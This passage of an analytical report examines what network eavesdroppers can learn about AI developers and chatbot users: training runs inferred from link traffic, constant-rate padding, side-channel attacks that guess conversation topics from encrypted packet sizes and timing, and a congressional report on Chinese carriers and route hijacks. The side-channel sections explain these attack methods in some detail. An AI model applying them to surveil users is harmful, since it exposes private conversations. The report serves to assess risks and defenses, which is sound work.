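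Encryption at the optical layer does remove the pattern, provided that the signal always runs at full speed.

### Experiments on inferring training from traffic

The most relevant experiment took place inside a data center. Jiang and colleagues at the Chinese University of Hong Kong and Huawei Cloud built LLMPrism to diagnose slow training jobs on a platform whose customers don't reveal how they set up their jobs. It relied mainly on flow records from the network switches.

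LLMPrism first groups chips that exchange data, since chips working on different jobs don't need to do so. It then uses a map of which chips share a machine to join groups that belong to the same job. It found 19 training jobs on 2,880 chips from one minute of records, and the researchers checked the result with the people running the jobs.

LLMPrism can also identify how a job divides its work. Pipeline transfers between two chips tend to be the same size, while data-parallel transfers vary in size and come at the end of a step. On five jobs of 1,024 chips each, LLMPrism classified every communicating pair correctly from one minute of records. Without a correction step that compares related pairs, its accuracy was 96 percent. In a separate test on 1,024 chips, it reconstructed the timing of each step to within 0.3 percent of a timeline recorded by software on the machines. *SkeletonHunter*,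 a tool for finding network faults, relies on a similar pattern, in which training traffic keeps using the same small set of paths.

An intruder in a carrier's network has much less data than LLMPrism, which had the address of every chip and the layout of the machines. An encrypted tunnel between two sites hides both. Using timing to find the boundaries between steps is the part of the method most likely to work on a leased link. Even with its better data, LLMPrism didn't estimate the size of any model.

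In *FLARE*, Shuvo, Hossain and colleagues (2025) tried to identify the type of model from encrypted traffic in federated learning, in which separate devices train a shared model and send their updates to a server. They connected three devices to a server over Wi-Fi and recorded packet sizes and times. They then used a classifier to try to distinguish convolutional networks, which the team used mostly for images, from recurrent networks, which it used for sequences such as sensor readings.

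The classifier scored over 98 percent on F1, a measure that penalizes both missed cases and false alarms, when its training data included every type of model in the test. It scored up to 91 percent on unfamiliar models. In a separate clustering of the traffic data, the two model families were easier to tell apart than models within the same family. The two families also trained on different kinds of data, which may explain some of the difference in their traffic.

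In *FLINT*, a related experiment, Shuvo, Ashik and Hossain (2026) used no packets, only the unencrypted messages in which a 5G base station tells each device when it may send or receive and how much. They sorted models into convolutional networks, recurrent networks and transformers, with an average F1 of 0.930. They note that models with similar numbers of parameters are hard to tell apart by volume, so timing has to separate them. This supports giving timing more weight than volume on a leased link too.

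Both experiments were far simpler than measuring a leading AI developer's model. The devices included a laptop and a small embedded computer, the models were tiny by comparison, and the experiments identified only the broad family a model belonged to. Almost all large language models are transformers, so an intruder would learn almost nothing from identifying the family of a developer's model.

None of these experiments used a production long-distance link. Li and colleagues connected clusters through spools of up to 500 kilometers of fiber, but they did so to find faster ways to train and didn't try to infer anything from the traffic. How well an intruder could measure a training run on a carrier's link is therefore largely untested in public.

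Research on electrical power gives some idea of how hard it is to hide the rhythm of training. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulated the power use of whole data centers. Its method detected at least 96 percent of training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, when the operator did not try to hide them and the meter took at least two readings per second. That is at least 600 readings for every one that a typical carrier counter takes.

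The researchers also tested eight ways to hide a run, and only extreme variation in the amount of work per step was effective. It hid training in up to 73 percent of five-minute observations, but over a full day the detection method still caught at least 87 percent of these runs. In small-scale tests, the variation also increased the computing needed to reach the same result by 93 to 267 percent. A developer can hide a run more easily on a network link, because it can disguise the traffic without changing how it trains.

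### What an intruder could conclude

The table ranks four conclusions from the most to the least reliable.

| Conclusion | What the intruder needs | What misleads him |
|---|---|---|
| The link is busy | Two counter readings | Dummy traffic |
| A training run has started or stopped | Weeks of counter readings | Other jobs, faults, work moved to another site |
| A large file has moved | Counter readings for each direction | Several kinds of file with similar sizes |
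| The model has a certain number of parameters | The size of one exchange and the developer's training method | Compression, partial updates, pipelines, shared or divided links |

An intruder can most easily tell that a link is busy, but that reveals little about the cause. A training run is more interesting to an intruder and still fairly easy to notice, because traffic changes sharply and then stays at its new level for weeks. Compression lowers that level, as does sending some of the traffic through a second carrier, but the dates of the run remain visible in both cases. If the link also carries a lot of other traffic, a heavily compressed run could be undetectable.

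The end of a run is harder to interpret than the start. MegaScale, a training system for large clusters, treats a sudden fall in network traffic as a sign of a hidden fault, but engineers still have to investigate the cause, according to *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025). An intruder has less information than they do. A fall that lasts an hour is probably due to a fault or maintenance. If the traffic stays low for a week, the run may have finished, failed or moved to another site.

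A large transfer after a training run ends would give an intruder more evidence. Suppose the traffic on a link rises on 3 March, falls on 26 April and stays low, and the site then sends about 2 terabytes to each of ten other data centers. The best explanation is that the site is sending a finished model to the data centers that will serve it. The transfer would also give the intruder a better estimate of the model's size than the training traffic did, because developers usually send the complete weights to each site. The number of bytes used for each parameter would still be uncertain.

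A single 12-terabyte transfer could be a checkpoint of a trillion-parameter model, part of a dataset or an ordinary backup. If transfers of exactly the same size recur every six hours throughout a training run, they are much more likely to be checkpoints.

Model size comes last because every step of the estimate needs information that the carrier doesn't have. The intruder can't get a useful result from the formula without knowing the training method, the compression and the number of links. He could learn more from changes over time. If a developer's exchanges grow from 2 to 6 terabytes between two runs and nothing else about the traffic changes, a larger model is a reasonable guess. He could rule out a switch from 1-byte to 3-byte numbers, but few other explanations.

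### Padding the link to a constant rate

Constant-rate padding hides all four. A device at each end continuously sends encrypted packets in a fixed pattern of sizes at a fixed rate. It fills them with the developer's data when there is any to send, and otherwise with dummy data that the receiving device discards. Someone in the carrier's network can't tell the two apart, and every counter reading is the same. Meier, Lenders and Vanbever (2022), in *ditto*, built such a system on programmable switches for leased long-distance links. On a 100 Gbit/s link, it carried up to 70 Gbit/s of real traffic with a negligible effect on performance. Above that level it starts to slow the traffic but still hides it, according to APNIC's *ditto prevents traffic-analysis attacks in WANs* (2022). At that ratio, a developer would need about 5.7 Tbit/s of capacity to carry the 4 Tbit/s bursts in the example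 without delay. The overhead might be smaller for training traffic, because its packets probably vary less in size than those of the internet traffic in the researchers' tests.

The dummy data costs little on a line with a fixed monthly price, and the developer can replace it with backups or other useful transfers. The main expense is the spare capacity, which nobody else can use. *RFC 9347*, an internet standard by Hopps, reduces the waste by packing several small packets, or parts of large ones, into each fixed-size packet. Its constant-rate mode is only for paths that the user fully controls and where bandwidth is guaranteed, so it suits a dedicated line much better than the public internet.

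A developer can also save capacity by sending data more slowly. At 1 Tbit/s, the 2-terabyte exchange takes 16 of the 20 seconds between exchanges, so only a fifth of the traffic is dummy data. The chips then have to keep computing while the data is on its way, as Meta's already do to some extent. If the sites exchange updates every 2,000 seconds, a constant 10 Gbit/s is enough, as long as training can tolerate a delay of nearly half an hour. If the developer padded the full 4 Tbit/s for the same exchange, 99.8 percent of the traffic would be dummy data.

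*TARANET* (2018), a design for anonymous communication, allows a lower-overhead variant in which the rate follows a schedule based on past traffic. That may work for an office with similar traffic every day, but on a training link the schedule would reflect the traffic levels of earlier runs and reveal them after a delay. The developer also has to put the padding device on its own side of any router that the carrier manages, because an intruder who controls that router could otherwise measure the unpadded traffic. The padding has to start before the first training job and continue after the last one ends, or its start and stop times would reveal the training dates.

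## What packet sizes and timing show about the use of AI services

An intruder who watches the link between two training sites learns how much data moves and when, but not what it means. Traffic between a chatbot and a single user can reveal more. Since 2024, several research teams have guessed the topic of a conversation, and sometimes its wording, from encrypted packets alone. An intruder in a carrier's network could try the same, but would need much finer data than the traffic totals carriers routinely keep.

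### Why an encrypted reply leaks

A language model generates its reply one token at a time. A long reply can take many seconds, so most chatbots stream it, sending each token or small group of tokens as soon as the model generates it. The user sees text almost immediately, and anyone monitoring the connection sees a series of small packets.

Chatbots protect this traffic with Transport Layer Security (TLS), the encryption that ordinary websites use. TLS hides the text, but an encrypted message is as long as the original plus a constant, as McDonald and Bar Or explain in *Whisper Leak* (2025). An ordinary web page also reveals message sizes, but only a few, while a streamed reply can reveal one for nearly every word, along with the pauses between them.

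Suppose a server sends the sentence "I need more details about your rash." one token at a time, adding 100 bytes of fixed data to each token. A token usually includes the space before the word, so the eight messages are 101, 105, 105, 108, 106, 105, 105 and 101 bytes long. Anyone who knows the size of the fixed data can subtract it to get the length of every token.

Many sentences fit the same lengths. *What Was Your Prompt?* (Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues, 2024), the source of the example sentence, notes that a sentence with one unknown four-letter noun and one unknown five-letter noun can be completed in nearly 800,000 ways. The researchers used a language model to pick the most likely one.

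### From token lengths to a guess at the text

The attacker picks out the chatbot's traffic from captured packets by the server's address and the protocol, rejoins messages that were split over several packets, and works out the token lengths. A one-character token is almost always a punctuation mark, so the attacker can use such tokens to divide the reply into rough sentences. A language model trained on pairs of token lengths and text then translates the first sentence's token lengths into English. A second model translates the rest, using the previous guess as context.

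Weiss and colleagues trained their models on GPT-4 replies from a public collection and tested them on 10,000 other replies. The models reconstructed 29 percent of first sentences almost perfectly and identified the topic of 55 percent. For whole replies, they identified the topic of 38 percent. On traffic captured from OpenAI and Microsoft services, they identified the topic of 18 to 53 percent of first sentences. They did worst on OpenAI's programming interface, which sent tokens in pairs.

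Their definition of a correct topic was generous. They counted a guess as correct if software rated its meaning as similar enough to the original. In one success, the model reconstructed a sentence about alcohol and liver function as one about alcohol and sleep. That guess would have misled an intruder who wanted to know which illness someone was asking about.

The attack also relied on patterns in the chatbot's replies, such as stock opening phrases. When the researchers trained their model on general web text instead of GPT-4 replies, their success rate on first sentences fell to 5 percent. Needing a chatbot's replies is only a small obstacle, since anyone with an account can collect them.

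### What the pauses add

Carlini and Nasr (2024), in *Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference*, used packet timing instead of token lengths. Many services speed up their models with speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all at once. This makes the timing of the packets depend on the text. If the text is predictable, the large model accepts the whole draft and several tokens leave together. If it rejects part of the draft, the reply slows down.

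On open-source systems, the researchers could tell after several exchanges whether a simulated user wanted medical advice or programming help, and were right 89.5 to 99.8 percent of the time. On ChatGPT's website, using packet sizes as well as timing, they were right after a single message 79 percent of the time for GPT-4 and 82 percent for GPT-4o. Guessing would have been right half the time, and the website test used only 40 questions.

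Sending tokens in groups did not reliably stop the attack. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus sometimes sent several tokens in one packet, and at first Carlini and Nasr could tell two known prompts apart only 60 percent of the time. Their accuracy rose to 100 percent when they used the packet sizes to estimate how many tokens each packet held.

Timing patterns also go out of date. After about a month, a classifier trained on GPT-3.5 did no better than guessing, probably because OpenAI had changed how it ran the model. The same attack on Claude still worked. An intruder would have to keep sending his own questions to each service to keep his classifier current.

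### One conversation in 10,000

Choosing between two topics is much easier than finding a few conversations on one topic among thousands of others. McDonald and Bar Or, of Microsoft, attempted the harder task with 28 models from different providers. They wrote 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal and sent each version to each model up to 100 times. They also sent 11,716 unrelated questions from the website Quora. They trained classifiers on the packet sizes and timing, holding back 20 of the 100 versions for testing.

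Each classifier's score is the area under its precision-recall curve, which reaches 100 percent when the classifier ranks every conversation on the topic above all the others. The best classifier scored above 97 percent for 17 of the 28 models. The lowest score was 71 percent, for one of Amazon's Nova models.

These scores come from data in which nearly half of the conversations were about money laundering. Suppose that in real traffic only 1 conversation in 10,000 is about money laundering, and that a classifier catches half of those but wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 of the rest. In a million conversations, it would correctly flag 50 of the 100 about money laundering and wrongly flag about 1,000 others. Only 50 of its roughly 1,050 flags, or about 5 percent, would be correct.

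McDonald and Bar Or projected their results to the same ratio and got much better figures. They estimated that for 17 models, a classifier set to catch 5 to 20 percent of the conversations on the topic would raise no false alarms. For eight of those models, it would still raise none if set to catch half.

The difference comes from the false-alarm rate. The projection assumes a rate of zero for those models because the classifier made no false alarms in the test, but the test was small. The published figures are consistent with a test set of about 2,340 unrelated questions, a fifth of the total. When the classifier catches half of the target conversations, a single false alarm in a set of that size would reduce the projected precision from 100 percent to 10.5 percent, the figure listed for four other models. A classifier that wrongly flagged 1 in 1,000 unrelated conversations would have about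 a 10 percent chance of making no false alarms in such a test.

Microsoft's blog post about the research, *Whisper Leak* (2025), acknowledges that the precision figures are projections limited by the amount and variety of the data. For 90 percent of its alarms to be right while it catches half of the conversations it is looking for, the classifier could wrongly flag only about 1 in 180,000 of the others. Even the researchers' largest dataset, 121,111 conversations with one model, is too small to confirm that rate.

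An intruder can improve his odds by watching the same people for longer. Suppose 1 user in 10,000 asks about the topic ten times in a month, while everyone else has 20 unrelated conversations. If the intruder flags a user only after two alarms, he catches about 99 percent of the users who ask about the topic, and they make up about 35 percent of the users he flags. This assumes that false alarms are independent, but an accountant who often asks about tax might set off the classifier repeatedly.

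### Fixes and remaining leaks

The Microsoft researchers began warning providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI introduced fixes in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October, while some other providers declined or did not respond. OpenAI and Microsoft now add text of random length to each streamed message, and Microsoft says Mistral's fix has a similar effect. The network company Cloudflare had already added random-length text in March 2024, after the work by Weiss and colleagues. The results for the 28 models predate the 2025 fixes.

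Each defense that McDonald and Bar Or tested helped, but none was complete.

| Defense | Score before | Score after | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random padding of each message | 97.5% | 92.9% | Leaves the timing visible |
| Sending five tokens at a time | 98.2% | 94.8% | Text appears in larger jumps |
| Adding dummy packets at random | 98.1% | 93.3% | Two to three times the traffic |

All three results are for GPT-4o mini, for which the defenses were unusually ineffective. For most of the other models tested, sending five tokens at a time removed most of the risk.

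Microsoft considers the leak that remains after its fix too small to be a practical risk. The company is judging its own product, but results from the main test partly support its view. In that test, a score of about 93 percent for the same model corresponded to a projected precision of only 0.4 percent if the classifier caught half of the conversations. But if it caught just 5 percent, the projected precision was 100 percent, so a spy who needed only a few hits might still find the attack useful.

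A developer's defenses may not protect people who use its models through other companies' products. *NetEcho* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared seven common ways of providing AI services and found full protection in only one, the chatbots that large developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google run themselves. Other companies connect their own web pages to the same models through a programming interface. Those pages often stream the reply one token at a time, even if the developer sent the tokens in groups.

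In tests with ten medical topics, Zhang and colleagues identified the right one 73 percent of the time for GPT-4o's programming interface, 92 percent for a chatbot built on a GPT model, and 98 percent for DeepSeek's own chatbot. They also recovered about 70 percent of the information in conversations with medical and legal applications. Both applications covered a narrow subject, and the researchers could first send them thousands of questions.

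Zhang and colleagues found no padding in OpenAI's programming interface, but McDonald and Bar Or report that OpenAI added random padding to streamed responses. The two teams seem to disagree, but they may have examined the service at different times.

*A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) shows that the problem extends beyond a few chatbots. The researchers recorded 60,000 exchanges with ten small models on their own server and identified the model with 97.7 percent accuracy. From the replies alone, they could tell which of six kinds of request a user had made, such as a summary or a piece of code, 67 percent of the time.

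Speculative decoding also remains a source of leaks. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026), a survey, cites an attack that identified queries from packet sizes with over 90 percent accuracy. The sizes revealed how many drafted tokens the large model had accepted. Schneier on Security's *Side-Channel Attacks Against LLMs* (2026) quotes researchers who propose padding packets and sending together all the tokens from each round of drafting and checking.

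AI agents carry out tasks by calling models and other tools many times, and this traffic reveals more to an observer. *ANT* (2026), a dataset for studying it, shows bursts near the start of each step an agent takes. Pouryousef and colleagues ran teams of agents on ten kinds of task and identified the task from a single agent's traffic 66.5 to 78 percent of the time. Padding alone would not hide the order and timing of the steps.

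Exploiting some other leaks takes more than watching the network. *Mirage* (2026), for example, defends against attackers who send their own requests to a service and use the response times to find out what other users have asked.

### What an intruder in a carrier would need

Microsoft says a state-backed attacker at an internet provider could use its method, and Carlini and Nasr include a hacked router among the places where an attacker could observe traffic. The Salt Typhoon hackers controlled carrier routers and copied packets from selected customers. No public source shows that they analyzed chatbot traffic.

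The attack needs the size and time of nearly every packet in a reply, which neither interface counters nor flow records provide. When Pouryousef and colleagues used only the total volume of a reply, their accuracy in identifying the kind of request fell from 67 to 37 percent, compared with 17 percent for guessing. Accuracy would probably be lower still with real flow records, because one connection can carry several replies.

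Many carriers sample their traffic to keep flow records manageable. If a router examines 1 packet in 1,000, a reply of 300 packets has only about a 26 percent chance of appearing in the records.

An intruder would therefore have to capture packets, and the best place to do so is near the user. Suppose 50 people in an office each receive 20 chatbot replies a day, averaging 300 packets per reply. Recording each packet's time and size in eight bytes would produce 2.4 megabytes a day, which would be easy to send out unnoticed. Near the service, an intruder would have to handle far more traffic, often spread over several carriers, and might have trouble finding the right packets. ChatGPT's website used Cloudflare in 2024, so Carlini and Nasr captured all traffic between their test user and Cloudflare's network, which also serves many other websites.

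Many companies send their employees' traffic through a virtual private network (VPN), which makes the attack much harder because it puts all the traffic inside one encrypted tunnel. If 40 employees receive replies at once, at 25 packets a second each, the intruder sees 1,000 packets a second between the same two addresses. He would have to work out which packets belong to which reply before classifying any of them. Pouryousef and colleagues assumed that the attacker had already separated each exchange from the rest. A VPN offers less protection to someone working alone at home, because the tunnel may contain only one reply at a time.

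The most plausible target is therefore one person rather than a whole company. An intruder who had already chosen an engineer at an AI developer could capture packets on her home line and look for questions about a particular chip. He would need a classifier trained on that topic and on the service she uses. If the service padded its replies, or she used a chatbot the classifier was not trained on, he would probably learn only when and for how long she used it.

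### What the traffic shows about the developer

The same packets reveal much less about the company that runs the chatbot, and an intruder can learn how busy a service is without packet-level data.

| Data the intruder has | What it shows about users | What it shows about the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic totals on the developer's internet links | Nothing about individuals | Daily changes in demand, sudden falls |
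| Full flow records | Which addresses use the service, when and how much | Which networks and regions its traffic goes to |
| Packet sizes and times for separate replies | A guess at the topic, language or task | Changes in how the service streams its replies |
| Packet sizes and times in a shared tunnel | Very little about individuals | Total volume and busy periods |

Traffic totals are only a rough guide to demand because they measure bytes rather than conversations. If an average text reply takes 75 kilobytes, including the fixed data sent with each token, one 1.5-megabyte image adds as much traffic as 20 replies. Traffic also rises when a developer starts padding its messages, even if it gains no users. An intruder could estimate growth more reliably by comparing the same hour from week to week, as long as the developer hadn't moved traffic to another carrier.

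An outage would show up as a sudden fall in traffic, but users notice outages just as quickly and complain about them in public. The intruder might learn which data center's link lost traffic, though the developer could have rerouted that traffic for maintenance.

Launch dates are harder to predict from this traffic because most of the increase in use comes after the launch, when the date is public. Tests before the launch might give the intruder an earlier clue. Pouryousef and colleagues could distinguish two models built on the same base model, so a new model might well stream its replies with a recognizable timing pattern. But the intruder would have no examples of an unreleased model's traffic to train on. He might notice an unfamiliar pattern without knowing whether it came from a new model or from a change in how the developer runs an old one.

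Carlini and Nasr found that the June 2023 version of GPT-4 answered easy and hard questions at the same speed, while a version released in April 2024 was twice as fast on easy ones. Weiss and colleagues noticed that OpenAI grouped tokens more often during the day than at night, possibly because its servers were busier. Both teams had only ordinary access to the services, so an intruder could learn the same things about a public model by opening an account. Access to a carrier would help only with models the developer was still testing with selected customers, and the intruder would have to know which customers' lines to watch.

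## What Chinese state carriers can see from inside the United States

The Salt Typhoon hackers had to break into American carriers before they could watch any traffic. The Chinese state-owned carriers China Telecom, China Mobile and China Unicom already have equipment in American data centers, and other networks routinely hand them traffic. *Stranger Pings* (2026), a bipartisan report released on 4 August by the House Select Committee on China, is the most detailed public account of that equipment. It argues that the equipment gives Beijing a second way to watch American traffic. The committee has strong evidence that the carriers are still in the United States, but much weaker evidence that they have used their position to spy.

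### What the carriers kept

Under Section 214 of the Communications Act, a carrier needs the FCC's permission to sell international telephone service and some other regulated services. The FCC denied or revoked that permission for all three carriers because it found them vulnerable to exploitation, influence and control by the Chinese government. Its orders covered only those services and didn't require the companies to remove equipment, leave data centers or disconnect from other networks. The companies therefore turned to services that don't need this permission, including internet transit and private corporate networks.

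The committee subpoenaed the companies' records in April 2025 and interviewed eight of their employees under oath that September. It also used federal records, archives of internet routes, and scans by Shodan and Censys, two services that search the internet for reachable devices.

| Carrier | FCC action | Presence in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| China Mobile | Denied its application in 2019 | 39 entries for points of presence in 27 facilities |
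| China Telecom | Revoked its authorization in 2021 | Ten active points of presence in seven metropolitan areas |
| China Unicom | Revoked its authorization in 2022 | Equipment in about ten data centers |

A point of presence is a site where a carrier keeps equipment and connects to other networks. These figures are reliable because they come mainly from the companies' own records and testimony.

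Beijing might not need help from anyone in the United States to make one of these networks copy or redirect traffic. In the interviews, one witness called China Mobile's US subsidiary "basically a sales team", and another said it had no network engineers. China Telecom's subsidiary keeps no records of traffic flows, so its staff could not tell whether the parent company had changed routes through American equipment. China Unicom's border routers let specified traffic from its Hong Kong parent skip the usual screening.

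The subsidiaries don't always know whom they are serving. A compliance official at China Unicom's subsidiary admitted not knowing who some customers in China were. China Mobile bought American data-center space and connections for CloudRadium, a Hong Kong hosting company, from suppliers that were often unwilling to deal directly with unvetted customers. Defense One's *Chinese telecoms kept footholds in US despite crackdowns, probe finds* (2026) puts one contract at $480,000 over four years. An AI developer that rents space in a shared data center may therefore be sharing it with customers that even the building's operator can't identify.

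### What the carriers see without diverting anything

The committee claims that "any query, prompt, or output" crossing infrastructure these companies manage is "potentially visible to Chinese intelligence services". It bases this partly on China's 2017 National Intelligence Law, which requires companies to support state intelligence work. Beijing denies that the law compels companies to take part in illegal espionage, according to Defense One. The committee's report gives no example of anyone intercepting a prompt.

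A carrier sees only the traffic that other networks send through it. Someone in Chicago using a chatbot hosted in Virginia would normally reach it over American networks, but traffic from an American company's Shanghai office to servers in California would very probably cross one of the three carriers. Encryption would still hide the text of a prompt, and the carrier could at best guess the topic from the size and timing of packets. The committee's claim is therefore reasonable for metadata but exaggerated for content.

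China Unicom can also learn about its customers through their contracts. Its terms for dedicated internet access required customers to supply network-usage information, such as IP addresses and domain names. These details would help an analyst work out which traffic belongs to which company.

The committee warns that carriers with equipment at major connection hubs may gain a view of traffic flows there. But equipment in the same building doesn't automatically receive other customers' traffic. To see data on a private cable between two other customers, a carrier would have to tap the cable or get into the equipment at one end. China Mobile's American connections can carry up to 1,380 gigabits per second in total, less than half the capacity of the single data-center link in the Kansas example, so they could not carry most of the data that AI developers move inside the country.

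About a quarter of China Telecom's transmission hardware in the United States still comes from Huawei, the Chinese equipment maker. This adds little to what Beijing could see, since the Chinese state already owns China Telecom, though the committee treats it as a further risk.

### How a false announcement diverts traffic

A carrier can also attract traffic that would not normally cross its network. The internet consists of more than 70,000 networks, according to Shepardson at Reuters. These networks use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to share which addresses they can reach. A network announces a block of addresses to its neighbors, each neighbor adds its own identifying number to the announcement and passes it on, and routers elsewhere use the resulting list of networks as a path to the block.

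Suppose an AI developer announces a block of 1,024 addresses that includes its chatbot's servers. A network in Hong Kong then announces 256 of those addresses as its own. Neighboring networks that don't check the claim accept it and pass it on. A router that has both routes prefers the one for the smaller block, even if the path is longer. Every network that accepted the false route then sends its traffic for those 256 addresses to Hong Kong.

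The Hong Kong network could instead announce the whole block of 1,024 addresses. Routers would then have two routes of equal size and choose between them mainly by business preference and path length. Many American networks would keep the correct route, and the false one would attract traffic mostly from networks closer to Hong Kong.

Once the traffic arrives, the hijacker can discard it, but then the chatbot stops working for the affected users and the developer soon notices. To spy quietly, the hijacker has to copy the packets and send them on to the real servers. It needs at least one neighboring network that still has the correct route, because otherwise the packets would come straight back. If the forwarding works, users may notice only a short delay.

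The false announcement diverts traffic in only one direction. A hijacker who announces the chatbot's addresses receives what users send, while the replies return along their own routes. He can see which addresses use the service, when, and roughly how long each message is. Guessing a topic from a streamed reply requires intercepting the reply, so he would have to announce the users' addresses instead. An intruder on a router near one user has a simpler task, since traffic in both directions usually passes through it.

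Networks can reject many false announcements by checking them against signed records. Cloudflare explains that one kind of record confirms which network may announce a block of addresses. A hijacker may get around this check by listing the rightful owner at the end of a forged path, so engineers are adding a second kind of record that covers the path itself. Neither kind protects traffic from networks that don't check the records.

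Engineers' mistakes can have the same effect as a hijack. In April 2010, China Telecom spread false routes for about 37,000 address blocks for roughly 18 minutes. The committee says this affected about 15 percent of the internet's destinations. Corbin (2010), in *Report finds China ‘hijacked’ 15% of global Web traffic*, described it as 15 percent of the world's traffic. But the number of routes doesn't measure how much data moved, because a false route may reach few networks and the address block may receive little traffic.

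### The count of 108,891 events

The committee identified 108,891 events between January 2018 and May 2025 in which networks associated with Chinese or Hong Kong carriers announced American addresses without authorization. They affected at least 477 US networks, including telecommunications companies, large corporations and operators of critical infrastructure. The public report doesn't identify an AI developer among them.

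Each event had to last at least an hour, appear in an independent detection source, and either replace the normal origin of a route or cover a smaller block within it. The committee also excluded cases where public records suggested that the announcement was authorized. These rules exclude many brief errors and would have excluded the 2010 incident. They can't exclude every innocent case, because a company may let an Asian carrier announce its addresses without updating the public records.

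An "event" in this count is a single observation of a route, not a separate victim or attack. Affected networks averaged 228 events each, so some events may be repeated sightings of the same problem. The committee's two examples of individual American networks involve far fewer incidents, at least nine from China Mobile in one case and at least three from China Unicom in the other. Shepardson reports that the US Justice and Defense departments have accused China Telecom of misrouting American traffic on "at least six occasions". That figure covers one carrier and uses a different standard of evidence, but the gap still shows that the total depends heavily on what is counted.

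The committee accepts that some of the events may have resulted from configuration errors or poor management. It argues that the motive is secondary because any diversion gives Beijing a chance to look at the traffic. This is a fair description of the risk, but it means the number counts opportunities to look at traffic. Nobody has published how much traffic moved in each event or whether anyone copied it.

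September 2024 was close to an average month in the report's data, although the report describes a "massive surge" then, when the Salt Typhoon intrusions into internet providers became public under that name. The report counts 1,305 events that month, 49 of them from China Mobile's networks, compared with monthly averages of about 1,223 and 47 over the 89 months of the study.

The report also dates more than 65,000 of the events to after 18 October 2018, which complicates this comparison because as many as 44,000 could have occurred in the first nine and a half months of that year. If so, the later months averaged roughly 820 events, and September 2024 had about 60 percent more. That increase might be worth investigating, but the committee would need to show that the count didn't rise as much in other months.

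Outside checks of the total are hard to assess. According to a footnote in the report, Cloudflare and other experts independently confirmed it, while Defense One reports that they verified "portions" of the routing analysis. The committee also used Cloudflare's own data as a source. It has kept the underlying list of events in an annex, and no routing specialist appears to have published a review of the list.

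Specialists have disagreed about similar claims before. In a 2018 paper that the committee cites, researchers at the US Naval War College and Tel Aviv University accused China Telecom of hijacking traffic for espionage. The Internet Governance Project's *The folly of treating routing hijacks as a national security problem* (2018) objected that the paper treated an internet governance problem as a national security one. Doug Madory, then an internet analyst at Oracle, took no position on the motives but confirmed that China Telecom had misdirected traffic, "whether intentionally or not", according to Packt Hub. He had spent much of 2017 trying to stop the misdirection.

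An apparent hijack can turn out to be a false alarm. In May 2026, a member of a mailing list for network operators accused a small network of hijacking addresses from several Chinese carriers. Xu (2026) replied on the list that wider routing data showed the network had announced none of them. The committee required a second source for each of its events, which makes this kind of error less likely, but outsiders can't check how well the rule worked.

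### The routes to Salt Typhoon's servers

The committee found its most direct link to the hackers in the routes to 58 address blocks that it ties to Salt Typhoon servers. It checked these routes every eight hours from 22 to 25 September 2024 and found China Mobile's international network in them at least 192 times. The committee concludes that the carrier helped keep the servers reachable while American defenders were trying to cut them off.

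A network appears in a route whenever it carries traffic for someone else, which networks routinely do. Checking every eight hours for four days gives 12 checks. If 16 of the 58 blocks had a stable route through China Mobile, the network would appear 192 times even if no routes changed. The report doesn't break down the figure, so this is only one possible explanation.

The committee also doesn't report how many routes it examined or how often other large carriers appeared in them. If an American or European carrier appeared 500 times, China Mobile's 192 would look unremarkable. Four days of data are too few to show whether China Mobile's share changed when the hacking became public. If China Mobile had dropped the routes, the servers might have remained reachable through other networks.

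The address blocks are also an imprecise guide to the hackers. The committee cites the August 2025 advisory as its source for the blocks, but NSA acknowledges that the activity in that advisory only partly overlaps with Salt Typhoon's. The advisory also covers several years, so some servers may not have been in use in September 2024. The smallest block that most networks accept contains 256 addresses, and a hosting company may rent the rest of a block to unrelated customers.

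The finding also does not show that the traffic crossed equipment in the United States. China Mobile's US subsidiary has no network number of its own and uses the international network's. A route lists that same number wherever the traffic crosses the network, so a route through Hong Kong would look the same as one through Los Angeles.

The committee also found that the number of routing updates from China Telecom's American network tended to rise and fall with the number from Qihoo 360, a Chinese security company under US trade restrictions. The correlation was 0.53, where 1 is a perfect match. Directly connected networks often update their routes together, so some correlation is normal. The committee counted updates in 145 intervals of 15 minutes, or about 36 hours, and gave no figures for other pairs of networks or quieter weeks.

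The committee says it doesn't allege that China Mobile's American staff knew of or took part in the hacking, and that the routes don't definitively connect the company to it. Elsewhere it argues that the carriers' presence "could have facilitated" the campaign. In Insurance Journal's (2026) summary of the committee's case, the carriers' connections were "potentially opening the door" to the hackers. But the documented break-ins used stolen passwords and unpatched equipment, and the committee's report doesn't show a hacker entering an American carrier through any of the three companies.

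Li Yan, who heads a technology institute at a state-run research organization in Beijing, makes the same objection in *US Congress ‘Salt Typhoon’ report politicizes cybersecurity, lacks technical evidence*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. He accepts that it is reasonable to study such connections but says, correctly, that the committee has not demonstrated a causal link to Salt Typhoon. He overstates his case when he says the report offers no routing records. The committee did analyze them, though it didn't publish the full data. The article calls the report "upcoming", so he may have been responding to press coverage.

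The Chinese embassy in Washington accused the United States of stretching national security too far, according to Defense One. The three carriers didn't respond to the outlet's questions. But China Telecom's subsidiary told the committee that it had experienced no routing incidents since joining MANRS, an industry routing-security program. The committee replied that the public record isn't detailed enough to confirm this.

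### The FCC's proposal on interconnection

On 30 April 2026, the FCC proposed to bar American carriers from connecting their networks, without its prior approval, to companies on its Covered List of suppliers it considers a national security risk. It also asked whether the ban should extend to those companies' points of presence and data centers. The rule was not final when the committee published its report. The committee wants Congress to put the ban into law, pay to remove the riskiest equipment, and require logs from whatever remains in the meantime.

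The ban would remove many of the connections in the committee's report, but traffic between the United States and China would still have to reach a Chinese carrier somewhere. American networks could hand it over in Tokyo or Singapore, and the Chinese carrier would see the same packets. The committee also acknowledges that the FCC can't stop a foreign network from announcing false routes to other networks abroad. Better route checks by those networks would do more than the ban to prevent diversion.

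Marc Rogers, a telecommunications security expert, supports many of the committee's recommendations but told Defense One that replacing equipment on a large scale would be like "bulldozing an entire city and building a new one". Requiring logs would be much cheaper. Traffic records from the carriers' American equipment could show how much data a suspicious route attracted, something the committee could not determine.

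### What diversion can reach at an AI developer

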